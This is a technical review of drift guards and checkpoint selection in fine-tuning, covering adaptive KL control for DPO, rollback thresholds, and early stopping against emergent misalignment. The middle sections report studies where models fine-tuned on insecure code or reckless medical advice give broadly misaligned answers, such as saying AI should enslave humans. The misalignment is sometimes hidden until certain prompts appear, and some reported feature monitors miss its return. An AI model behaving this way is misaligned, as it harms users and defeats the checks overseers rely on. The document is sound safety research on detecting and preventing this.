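A method called DualLoop-DPO applies feedback control to DPO's $\beta$. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, combines a fast loop, which temporarily raises $\beta$ on batches where the model is uncertain, with a slow loop that responds to drift:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,\exp\left(0.01\cdot\frac{\overline{\text{KL}}_t - 0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

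Here $\overline{\text{KL}}$ is a running average in which each new measurement has a weight of 10 percent. The slow loop does not respond to errors of less than 10 percent, and it keeps $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2. Training lasts only 120 steps, so the loop has little time to act. If the KL stayed 20 percent above target throughout, $\beta$ would rise by 27 percent. If the KL stayed at twice the target, $\beta$ would rise by a factor of 3.3.

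The direction of the correction is also questionable. Chai argues that a high $\beta$ enlarges the updates and causes excessive drift, yet the slow loop raises $\beta$ when drift is too high. A higher $\beta$ does bring the optimum of the DPO loss closer to the reference model, but it also multiplies the gradient. For a single pair, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the gradient until the preferred answer has gained about 8.8 nats on the rejected one, and reduces it after that. In a short run, many pairs may never reach that point, so the correction could speed up the drift it is meant to reduce. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, weaken this effect.

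Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 300 preference pairs and compared DualLoop-DPO with versions that used a fixed or scheduled $\beta$ and with two earlier adaptive methods, Beta-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, and Epsilon-DPO, which adjusts it for each example. Two language models judged the answers to 200 new prompts. DualLoop-DPO won 87 percent of comparisons with the original model and 86 percent of those with the fixed and scheduled versions. Against the adaptive methods, it won 91 percent of comparisons according to one judge and 64 percent according to the other.

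These win rates are hard to reconcile with an earlier test on 50 prompts, in which the model trained with the best fixed $\beta$ beat the original model 92 percent of the time according to one judge and 84 percent according to the other. DualLoop-DPO did about as well against the original model. Two models that do equally well against a third would normally split their direct comparisons about evenly, but DualLoop-DPO won 86 percent. This is possible because model judges aren't always consistent, but the size of the advantage is doubtful. The stated margin of about 3 points is also too narrow. It treats 400 decisions as independent, although both judges saw the same 200 pairs, and it leaves out variation between training runs, since each method had only one random seed.

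The experiment provides no direct evidence that the controller limits drift, because Chai does not report the KL that any run reached. It also does not explain how the KL was estimated or make clear whether the target of 0.04 nats is per token, which would be 8 nats over a 200-token answer, or per answer, which would be almost no change. Removing the running average lowered the win rate from 86 to 78 percent, and removing the fast loop lowered it to 80 percent, but no test removed the slow loop entirely.

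On safety prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset, the judges considered DualLoop-DPO's answer safer than the original model's 30.5 percent of the time, so the guard did not preserve the original model's safety. DualLoop-DPO did beat the fixed version in 83 percent of their comparisons.

### A threshold tuned on the reported benchmark

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard that measures a different kind of drift. The reward model compares answers along three learned dimensions, which correspond loosely to qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. The language model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the guard calculates each dimension's share of the variation in the answers' scores. Drift is the KL divergence of the current shares from those at the start of training. If the three shares were equal at the start, drift would reach 0.2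 when one had grown to about 65 percent.

When drift exceeds the threshold, the controller gives less weight to the dimension that has grown and multiplies the ordinary KL penalty by 1.5, up to a ceiling. Once drift falls back below the threshold, both settings gradually return to normal. The penalty can rise from its starting value to the ceiling in eight steps but takes about 300 to return.

This measure can stay at zero while the model moves far from the reference model, if the shares don't change. It could also miss an exploit that all eight answers have in common, because it tracks how much the answers differ.

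Umer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three epochs at several thresholds. They scored each version on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and corrected the win rate for answer length.

| Drift threshold | Win rate (%) | Drift at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 55.21 | 0.03 |
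| 0.20 | 56.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 55.62 | 0.08 |
| no guard | 52.84 | 0.11 |

A guard that reacts too early can therefore be as bad as no guard. Umer and colleagues suggest that some concentration on one dimension is legitimate learning, and that the lowest threshold undoes it. The differences between the three middle settings are too small to rank them. Each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.8 points if it were based on 805 simple wins and losses.

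They probably chose the threshold using the same benchmark they report. Their headline result, 56.51 percent, is the highest value in the sweep, and they describe no separate validation set. They may have fixed 0.20 before running the sweep, but they don't say so. They also varied the number of dimensions on AlpacaEval and kept the value with the highest score. The bias from choosing settings this way could easily account for the 1.3-point advantage of 0.20 over 0.10, but it can't explain the method's 14.6-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward score.

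It is also unclear how the guard produced its gain of 3.7 points. Without it, drift was 0.04 after the second epoch and 0.11 after the third. Both values are below the thresholds of 0.20 and 0.40, yet the runs with those thresholds scored higher than training without the guard. Either drift temporarily rose above the threshold between those measurements, or part of the difference is variation between runs. Luck alone is a less likely explanation because the guard produced a similar gain of 4 points with a smaller reward model.

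Stopping earlier would have achieved most of the improvement. The unguarded run scored 55.92 percent after the second epoch, only 0.6 points below the guarded run's result after the third. A developer would have needed a validation set to know to stop there. The guard's clearer advantage is that it makes the choice of stopping point matter less. By the fifth epoch the unguarded run had fallen to 47.82 percent, while the guarded run still scored 56.47 percent.

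### Rolling back after a collapse

An experiment with image classifiers shows how much can depend on a rollback threshold. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained classifiers to withstand small changes to images that are designed to cause errors. A form of this training that uses less compute can fail suddenly. Within one epoch, the classifier loses nearly all its resistance to strong attacks but still withstands the weak attack used in training, so the failure does not show in the training loss.

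Pan's guard tests the classifier on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy under a strong attack has fallen more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far, the guard replaces the parameters with a running average of their earlier values. In one run, this happened at the first sign of collapse, and the final accuracy under attack was 50.61 percent. When the same run was repeated with a threshold of 10 points, the guard did not respond to the first drop and reset the parameters one epoch later. By then, the average contained too many damaged parameters, and the final accuracy under attack was 7.94 percent.

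Lowering the threshold to 5 points left the results about the same, and lowering it to 3 caused several unnecessary resets that did little or no harm. With this guard, late alarms were far worse than false ones, whereas in the preference experiment the lowest threshold erased the benefit. Keeping full checkpoints also protects against late alarms better than keeping a running average, because later training can't alter a saved copy.

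Pan chose the 8-point threshold from earlier runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, and every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. These are the most extreme values seen so far, so further runs can only narrow the gap between them. If the 600 epochs are six full runs, there is a one-in-seven chance that the next healthy run will have a larger drop than any of them. The comparison between thresholds of 8 and 10 points isn't an independent test. The 10-point threshold missed the first drop in that run, so the drop must have been between 9.6 and 10 points, at the edge of the gap.

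The four runs with the chosen threshold are only weak evidence that the guard prevents collapse. None of them collapsed, compared with two of four runs without the guard, but the guard intervened in only one, so it doesn't explain why the other three succeeded. Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which runs collapse, and that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53 percent. In one unguarded run, accuracy collapsed on the test images but stayed high on the held-out images, so no threshold on the held-out images would have detected the collapse.

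To confirm a threshold, a developer has to set it in advance and then train new models with and without the guard, because old logs don't record how training would have continued after a reset. This takes many runs if collapses are rare. For a developer to be 95 percent confident that a guard misses fewer than one collapse in ten, the guard would have to catch 29 out of 29, which takes about 58 runs if half of them would collapse without it.

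## Experiments on stopping before fine-tuning damages alignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can damage its behaviour outside that task while the training loss and task score keep improving. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of harmful example starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Early stopping can prevent this damage only if the model learns the task before the damage begins.

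### A narrow task with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on held-out requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it.

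A safety threshold based on refusals can easily miss this damage. When Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the damaged model still refused 98.1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 99.0 percent for a model trained on secure code. They also point out that the 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

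### Stopping within a single pass through the data

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. One pass through the data took 43 steps of 128 examples. They also trained a control version of each model on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure examples from the harm that any fine-tuning can do. They repeated nearly every comparison with a second random seed.

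The alignment test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences on themes such as deception, violence and power, for example "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. A run counted as misaligned if its average score was significantly below the control's.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 ended 3.1 and 4.4 points below its controls, and Qwen3-235B ended 1.0 and 1.2 points below. Three other models became misaligned with one seed each, making seven affected runs. The damage tended to grow with model size, although the correlation of 0.67 depends on a few very large models.

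For each affected run, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control. They called this checkpoint safe and measured how much of the final model's skill at writing insecure code it already had. The safe checkpoints had 93 percent of that skill on average, and at least 90 percent in five of the seven runs. The table shows three of the seven runs, with the results of a separate search based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

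| Run | Last safe step, alignment | Task skill there | Last safe step, truthfulness | Task skill there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93.3% | 12 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75.1% | 36 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 98.5% | 3 | 5.9% |

Early stopping worked most clearly in the first row, where DeepSeek-V3.1 learned most of the task from about 1,000 examples. Its alignment score stayed close to the control's up to that point, then fell sharply.

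The right step to stop at is hard to know in advance, because the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 and varied between seeds of the same model. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so using the first run's stopping step for the second would have meant training for twice as long as was safe. These results support testing alignment at every checkpoint rather than stopping after a fixed number of steps.

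### What "safe" meant

A checkpoint counted as safe if the test found no significant difference from the control, which is weak evidence when the test is imprecise. The problem is most serious for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. Its final deficit with seed 200 was 2.29 points (p = 0.010), which implies a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the test was equally imprecise at step 36, a deficit of up to 1.7 points would have counted as safe, which is more than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B. On a ten-point scale, a standard error this large means that at least one of the two models compared had fewer than about 70 scored completions instead of 720, probably because the scoring left out answers that consisted of code. For a model with all 720 scored, a deficit of about a quarter of a point would have been significant, judging by the spread of GPT-4o's scores.

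Which runs count as affected also depends on the cut-off. With seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B ended 0.99 points below its control, almost the same deficit as one of the Qwen3-235B runs, but its p-value was 0.051, so it counted as unaffected. In the search based on truthfulness, the last safe checkpoint in two runs was step 40 of 43. The last three steps probably changed these models little, and it is more likely that their scores were close to the threshold throughout the last part of training.

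Even if a precise comparison shows that a model matches the control, the model may still be misaligned, because the control may have become worse too. For example, a DeepSeek-V3.1 control trained on secure code gave misaligned completions 22 percent of the time without any special prompt, and an early-stopped model that matched it would count as safe by this definition.

Schreiber and Goldstein used the same 240 sentences to detect the damage and to choose the safe steps, which favours checkpoints that happened to score well on those sentences. They did not confirm the chosen checkpoints on new prompts. They later collected 11,520 more completions from early-stopped and other models, but that number equals one completion of each of the same 240 sentences in each of the 48 combinations they tested. TruthfulQA is the closest to an independent check. If checkpoints before the last safe step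 were also safe, the chosen checkpoint passes TruthfulQA in six of the seven runs and fails in the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run.

Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge adds some uncertainty. A second judge agreed with it only moderately on 100 completions, with a reliability coefficient of 0.63, just below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein selected these completions from across the range of scores, so the check provides little evidence about the main comparison, between models trained on insecure code and controls. In that sample, the models trained on insecure code looked better aligned than the controls.

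### Two kinds of damage

Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, while the alignment score fell significantly in seven. In 11 of the 13, a safe checkpoint retained an average of 99 percent of the task skill. Early stopping failed in the other two because, at their last truthful checkpoints, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 had learned only 5.9 percent of the task and Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100 had learned none of it. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that these models learned something like general deceptiveness, of which insecure code was one instance.

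Only five of the 15 affected runs had both kinds of damage. Monitoring only the alignment score would therefore have missed eight damaged runs, and monitoring only truthfulness would have missed two. The truthfulness test could also react too late. In three of the five runs with both kinds of damage, alignment fell first, in one case 24 steps earlier. This fits poorly with the paper's explanation that truthfulness should decline earlier because it is closer to the training task.

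If the developer had to preserve both alignment and truthfulness, the average task skill retained would fall from 93 percent to about 80 percent. This assumes stopping each of the seven misaligned runs at the earlier of its two safe steps, and only four of the seven would keep at least 90 percent. Most of the drop comes from DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which counts as a success at step 36 by the alignment score but would have to stop at step 3 to preserve truthfulness. Of all 15 affected runs, 11 would still keep at least 90 percent.

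### Harmful medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90 percent of the learning. Every model except DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a safe checkpoint, always within the first four steps. At those checkpoints, the models had made on average 39 percent of the progress in training loss.

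That figure can't be compared directly with the 93 percent for code, because it measures how far the training loss had fallen, which can continue after the model's performance on the task levels off. Even so, alignment declined at early steps, which is a real difference from code. This is probably because advice that endangers patients resembles the behaviour that the alignment test is designed to detect, so learning the task partly means failing the test.

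Truthfulness was easier to preserve. It declined in seven of the 12 medical models, and four of those seven had a safe checkpoint with at least 90 percent of the loss progress. Schreiber and Goldstein give the rate as four in six because they leave out the model with no safe checkpoint.

### Prompts that bring the damage back

An early-stopped model may behave well under ordinary prompts and still have learned to misbehave. To test this, Schreiber and Goldstein used system prompts (instructions placed before the user's text) to tell DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, for instance, to be evil or to write insecure code.

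When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the control and 74 percent for the fully trained model. It did better than the control when the prompts mentioned code. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the damage in this model, but it mostly hid the damage in Qwen3-235B. Under three hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53 percent and far above the control's 21 to 27 percent. Only these two models became misaligned with both seeds, so the evidence is evenly split on whether early stopping removes the problem.

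Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that other remedies can hide misalignment in the same way. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. With up to 90 percent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But a model trained on a mixture with only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. Further training on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers did not fully remove such effects.

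Dubiński and colleagues' results are relevant to choosing a checkpoint, although they did not test early stopping. A model that misbehaves whenever a prompt resembles its training data could pass a test that uses only everyday questions. Developers should therefore include some prompts in the format of the training data, which takes little extra work.

### Does the damage come late?

Betley and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from their own checkpoints, and doubt that early stopping would be enough. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with five seeds and tested it every ten steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in coding behaviour before step 40 and in alignment at around step 40. That order favours early stopping, but the skill at writing insecure code continued to improve afterwards.

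Both studies found that the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned, but they differ on how much of the task it has learned by that point. That amount may depend on the model, and Schreiber and Goldstein did not test the one Betley and colleagues used. Betley and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure: besides sampling answers, they tracked the probability that the model gave to misaligned choices, which can rise before any misaligned answer appears in a small sample. A stopping rule based on these probabilities could trigger earlier than one based on the number of misaligned answers.

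The evidence that damage comes late in training is weaker when the training data consist of harmful advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared training loss with alignment for several models and datasets and found that misalignment usually increased steadily as the loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that had both a lower loss and better alignment than another. The largest advantage they found shrank as they sampled more answers, so it was probably noise.

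This fits the medical results better than the code results, but it doesn't contradict the code results, because a model can reach its full coding skill while its loss is still falling. Together, the experiments suggest that early stopping works best when the harmful task is easy to learn and unlike the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

### Monitoring weights instead of answers

Testing a model's answers at every checkpoint takes time. A drift guard could instead check the model's weights during training, without generating any text. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method by Fierro and Roger (2025) that measures the cosine similarity between the change in a model's weights and a direction associated with misalignment. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The evidence so far comes from models with 7 billion parameters, much smaller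 than those that Schreiber and Goldstein found most vulnerable to insecure code.

Signals that don't use a misalignment direction appear unreliable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They tracked gradient size and the cosine similarity between successive changes in the LoRA matrices, in which earlier work had found a sharp turn when misalignment began. They saw a spike near step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and the later phases of training had many peaks and troughs. A guard that reacted to such turns would give false alarms and miss real damage. The study did not test Fierro and Roger's signal, which measures the direction the weights are moving in rather than how sharply they turn.

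In the same experiment, a flaw in the data made a misaligned model's recovery look more durable than it was. Training on about 40 safe examples at first seemed to realign the model and protect it from further risky data, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, more risky data misaligned the model again. Brief training on safe examples after an alarm may therefore be less dependable than returning to an earlier checkpoint.

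### Changing the training instead of stopping it

Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's service, so they had no intermediate checkpoints. They tried training on small portions of the data one after another, but found this impractical and instead reduced the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. The resulting model kept 97.7 percent of the task skill, and its alignment deficit shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, a reduction of 76.5 percent. The starting figure is uncertain, because elsewhere they report GPT-4o's deficit on the same benchmark as 13.4 points out of 100, or 1.34 out of ten, which would make the reduction 58 percent. They tried only one reduced rate, so it isn't clear whether slower training is better than a shorter run at the normal rate.

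Other defences try to let the model learn the task while blocking the broader damage. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was a KL penalty computed on the training answers. Another, preventive steering, adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves. Inoculation prompting does something similar with words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The last defence mixes in 5 percent of ordinary safe examples, chosen because misaligned models find them much less probable than an aligned model does. These were the results for harmful medical advice:

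| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Misaligned answers to medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| preventive steering | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 52.5 |
| selected safe examples | 1.5 | 52.4 |

The second column measures how well the model learned its harmful task, so a high value means the defence did not interfere with that learning. Selected safe examples removed over 90 percent of the broad misalignment without reducing task skill. Early stopping never achieved this with medical data in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, although they used different models and a different alignment test. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, so small differences between defences mean little.

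The KL penalty and preventive steering can also keep models from learning harmless tasks. In one test by Kaczér and colleagues, models had to do algebra with the operators' meanings swapped. Accuracy reached 30 to 38 percent with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0 or 1 percent with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so the harm probably depends on how far the task departs from the model's existing behaviour. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised accuracy from 66 to 91 percent without preventive steering, but accuracy stayed at 66 percent with it.

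A more targeted defence penalises only the internal features that seem to cause misalignment. BLOCK-EM, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), identifies them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the activity in one layer of the model into many separate features. They selected 20 features that could induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in a misaligned one, and added a penalty to the training loss:

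$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\; s_k\,(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the model being trained, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and $s_k$ is 1 if misalignment raises the feature and −1 if misalignment lowers it. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

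Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the 20 features by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained on harmful financial advice. They then penalised these features while training the original model for one epoch on harmful material from each of six other domains, such as health and legal advice. At one setting of $\lambda$, BLOCK-EM reduced broad misalignment by 93 percent on average, lowered task performance by about 4 percent and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 points. They measured misalignment on different prompts from those used to select the features.

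With further epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, including when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalised one. It disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while the model generated its answer. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, but through features outside the chosen 20. Adding newly found features to the penalty kept misalignment lower but did not eliminate it. A developer who monitored only the original 20 features could see little change while harmful behaviour returned, and would still need to test the model's answers to know when to stop.

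## How much checkpoint choice changes the score in finished runs

In the experiments with insecure code, the reason for stopping early was damage outside the task, but most developers who compare checkpoints want the highest accuracy on the task itself. Chang and colleagues examined 1,038 checkpoints from 75 finished runs of supervised fine-tuning. On new questions, choosing a checkpoint gained almost nothing over keeping the final one, even though the best and worst checkpoints of a run differed by a median of 3.5 percentage points.

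### Three questions about the same runs

The runs used Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them trained with LoRA. Each model trained on about 2,700 maths problems or commonsense questions, usually in three passes. The tests were GSM8K (1,319 school-level word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems) and a set of 4,000 commonsense questions.

The design is paired. Within each finished run, every rule chooses among the same checkpoints, and the chosen and final checkpoints are scored on the same test questions. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation due to differences in model ability and task difficulty.

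Chang and colleagues compared three rules. The accuracy rule keeps the checkpoint that answers the most validation questions correctly, and the loss rule keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. The agreement rule, which needs no correct answers, treats the most common answer to each question among a run's checkpoints as if it were right and keeps the checkpoint that matches those answers most often.

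Let $A$ be accuracy on the test questions. For a rule $r$ that uses $n$ validation examples, they measure

$$G_r(n) = A(\text{chosen}) - A(\text{final}), \qquad H_r(n) = G_r(n) - G_{\text{loss}}(n), \qquad D_r = G_r(\text{all}) - G_r(32)$$

$G$ is the gain over the final checkpoint, $H$ is the gain over the loss rule, and $D$ is the benefit of using all the validation examples instead of 32. A paper that reports only $H$ can make a rule look useful when $G$ is zero, because the loss rule may do worse than keeping the final checkpoint.

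The table gives the results for the accuracy rule in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A configuration is one combination of model, task and training method. Chang and colleagues usually ran each configuration with three random seeds.

| Runs | More validation data ($D$) | Against the loss rule ($H$) | Against the final checkpoint ($G$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: 60 runs, 19 configurations | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | 0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
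| Commonsense: 12 new runs, 4 configurations | 0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | 1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| GSM8K, more validation questions: 12 runs, 4 configurations | 0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) | 0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) | 0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

In the 60 maths runs, the checkpoint chosen by the loss rule scored 0.70 points below the final checkpoint. This gap accounts for nearly all of the accuracy rule's 0.71-point lead over the loss rule. In the original 75 runs, the gap was 0.76 points [0.22, 1.32]. The agreement rule did about as well as the accuracy rule. In the maths runs, it scored 0.85 points above the loss rule [0.36, 1.40] and 0.15 above the final checkpoint [−0.08, 0.37].

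The interval for the gain over the final checkpoint includes zero in all three rows. For the maths runs, its upper bound is 0.35 points, so an average gain of half a point is unlikely in configurations like these. The accuracy rule beat the final checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and did worse in 10, and the study gives developers no way to predict which result they will get.

### Which results were planned

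Chang and colleagues designed three of these analyses post hoc, after the runs were finished and their test results existed: the 60-run analysis, the comparison with the loss rule in the larger set of runs, and the split-half test described below. The three analyses share many of the same runs, so their agreement does not count as replication.

The commonsense runs are the strongest check because Chang and colleagues fixed the protocol before training the 12 models and the choice of checkpoints before scoring them on the test. The GSM8K extension is a check of intermediate strength. They fixed its protocol before generating answers to 1,024 new validation questions, but they reused finished runs and existing test predictions.

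Both checks cover only four configurations. Chang and colleagues resampled whole configurations, which is sensible because the three seeds of one configuration are not independent evidence, but with only four to resample, the intervals are probably too narrow. A conventional t interval would be nearly twice as wide. In the commonsense runs, the accuracy rule's benefit from more data and its lead over the loss rule would still hold with the wider interval, but the benefit from more data in the GSM8K extension would not.

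### What more validation data buys

In the maths runs, the checkpoint chosen by the accuracy rule with 32 validation questions scored 0.31 points below the final checkpoint. The gap shrank to 0.17 points with 128 questions and 0.07 with 256, and it disappeared with the full set of just over 300. Choosing a checkpoint with a very small validation set can therefore be worse than using the final one, although the interval at 32 questions just includes zero.

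The reason is that scores on small question sets are noisy. For a model with 70 percent accuracy, a score on 32 questions has a standard error of 8 points and can only change in steps of 3 points. Checkpoints from the same run mostly differ in accuracy by much less than that. On about 300 questions, the standard error is still 2.6 points, though the checkpoints share part of that error.

In the GSM8K extension, the gain over the final checkpoint rose from −0.06 points with 32 questions to 0.27 with 512 and 0.35 with 1,024. It might have kept rising with a larger set, but scoring 11 checkpoints on 1,024 questions already requires generating 11,264 answers, and the gain could still be zero.

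The loss rule hardly benefited from more data. In the maths runs, the checkpoint it chose improved by 0.05 points [−0.05, 0.14], as one would expect if the rule errs mainly because the loss reaches its minimum at the wrong step, rather than because of noise.

### Half the questions to choose, half to check

On the full test set, the highest-scoring checkpoint in each of the 75 runs beat the final one by an average of 0.97 points. To find out how much of this gain was luck, Chang and colleagues randomly split each test set in half, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and scored it on both. They also swapped the halves, and repeated this for 200 splits per run.

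The selected checkpoint scored 1.33 points [0.92, 1.80] higher than the final one on the half of the items used to select it, but only 0.05 points [−0.22, 0.34] higher on the other half. The difference between these two leads is 1.29 points [1.01, 1.59]. Nearly all of the apparent gain is therefore same-item optimism, the bias from picking the highest of several noisy scores.

Halving the number of test questions raised the lead over the final checkpoint from 0.97 points to 1.33. If the lead were pure luck, it should have grown by a factor of the square root of two, to 1.37. A lead that came mostly from real differences in quality would have changed much less.

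Even the agreement rule gave somewhat optimistic results, with a gain of 0.28 points on the half of the questions used for choosing and a loss of 0.03 on the other half. The rule uses no correct answers, but it still tends to pick a checkpoint that happens to suit the questions used for choosing, so a checkpoint chosen without labels still needs to be tested on new questions.

Chance alone would produce part of the 3.5-point spread between the best and worst checkpoints. On GSM8K, eleven equally good checkpoints with 70 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors would differ by about 1.8 points from best to worst. Much of the rest probably comes from the earliest checkpoints, the first of which, at step 25, had trained on only 800 examples. On average, the final checkpoint scored within a point of the highest observed score, so most of the spread lies below the final checkpoint's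 score. A developer can lose a few points by keeping a poor checkpoint, but in these runs could gain hardly any by searching for a better one than the last.

### Validation loss and the quality of answers

Longer training can produce much larger deficits than the loss rule's 0.76 points. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 15 epochs on about 4,000 synthetic questions and answers. After each epoch, they measured the loss on 100 held-out examples and had a model judge compare the checkpoint's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They also scored every checkpoint on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

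| Epoch | Validation loss | Win rate, 100 held-out prompts (%) | Win rate, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0 | 28.2 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 44.1 | 30.1 |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8 | 29.8 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1 | 30.8 |

The loss was lowest after epoch 2, but the held-out win rate was highest after epoch 11. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have kept a model with little more than half the AlpacaEval win rate of the epoch 11 checkpoint. Between those two epochs, the typical probability that the model gave to each token of the reference answers fell from about 0.31 to 0.11, which raised the loss sharply. But a good answer can be worded in many ways, and a model that has become confident in its own wording will give a low probability to someone else's. This doesn't directly affect the win rate, because the judge reads only the model's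 own answers.

In this run, as in the work of Chang and colleagues, choosing by held-out answers was far better than choosing by loss, but no better than keeping the final checkpoint, which scored 30.8 percent against 29.8 for the one chosen by held-out answers. The peak at epoch 11 was largely luck. Epoch 11 scored 8.5 points above the average for epochs 7 to 15 on the 100 held-out prompts, but only 0.1 points above it on AlpacaEval. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 45 percent has a standard error of 5 points, which is too large to rank nine nearly tied checkpoints. Kaur and colleagues were right to reject the loss, and their held-out test was good enough to avoid the first few epochs, but this run gives no reason to prefer epoch 11 to epoch 15.

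With DPO, the final checkpoint can also be a poor default. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* describes DPO runs on UltraFeedback, a set of answers from many models with preferences based on GPT-4's scores. After each epoch, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared the checkpoint's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts with those of the starting model. The checkpoint's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell markedly. The evaluation loss did not track the win rate, so choosing a checkpoint by loss would mean keeping a weaker model, as would training to the end.

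The evidence for this is weaker than for supervised fine-tuning. Each DPO run used a single random seed, and the researchers used the same 805 prompts to find the peak and to report it. The best stopping point also varies a lot between set-ups. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate under a weak penalty peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch, whereas here it rose for several epochs.

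### Evidence in favour of the loss

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, viewed validation loss more favourably. They work at Baseten, which trains models for customers, and they used four customer datasets with a model judge for each task. For a fixed model, dataset and training recipe, lower loss was associated with higher judged quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relationship did not carry over from one model family to another.

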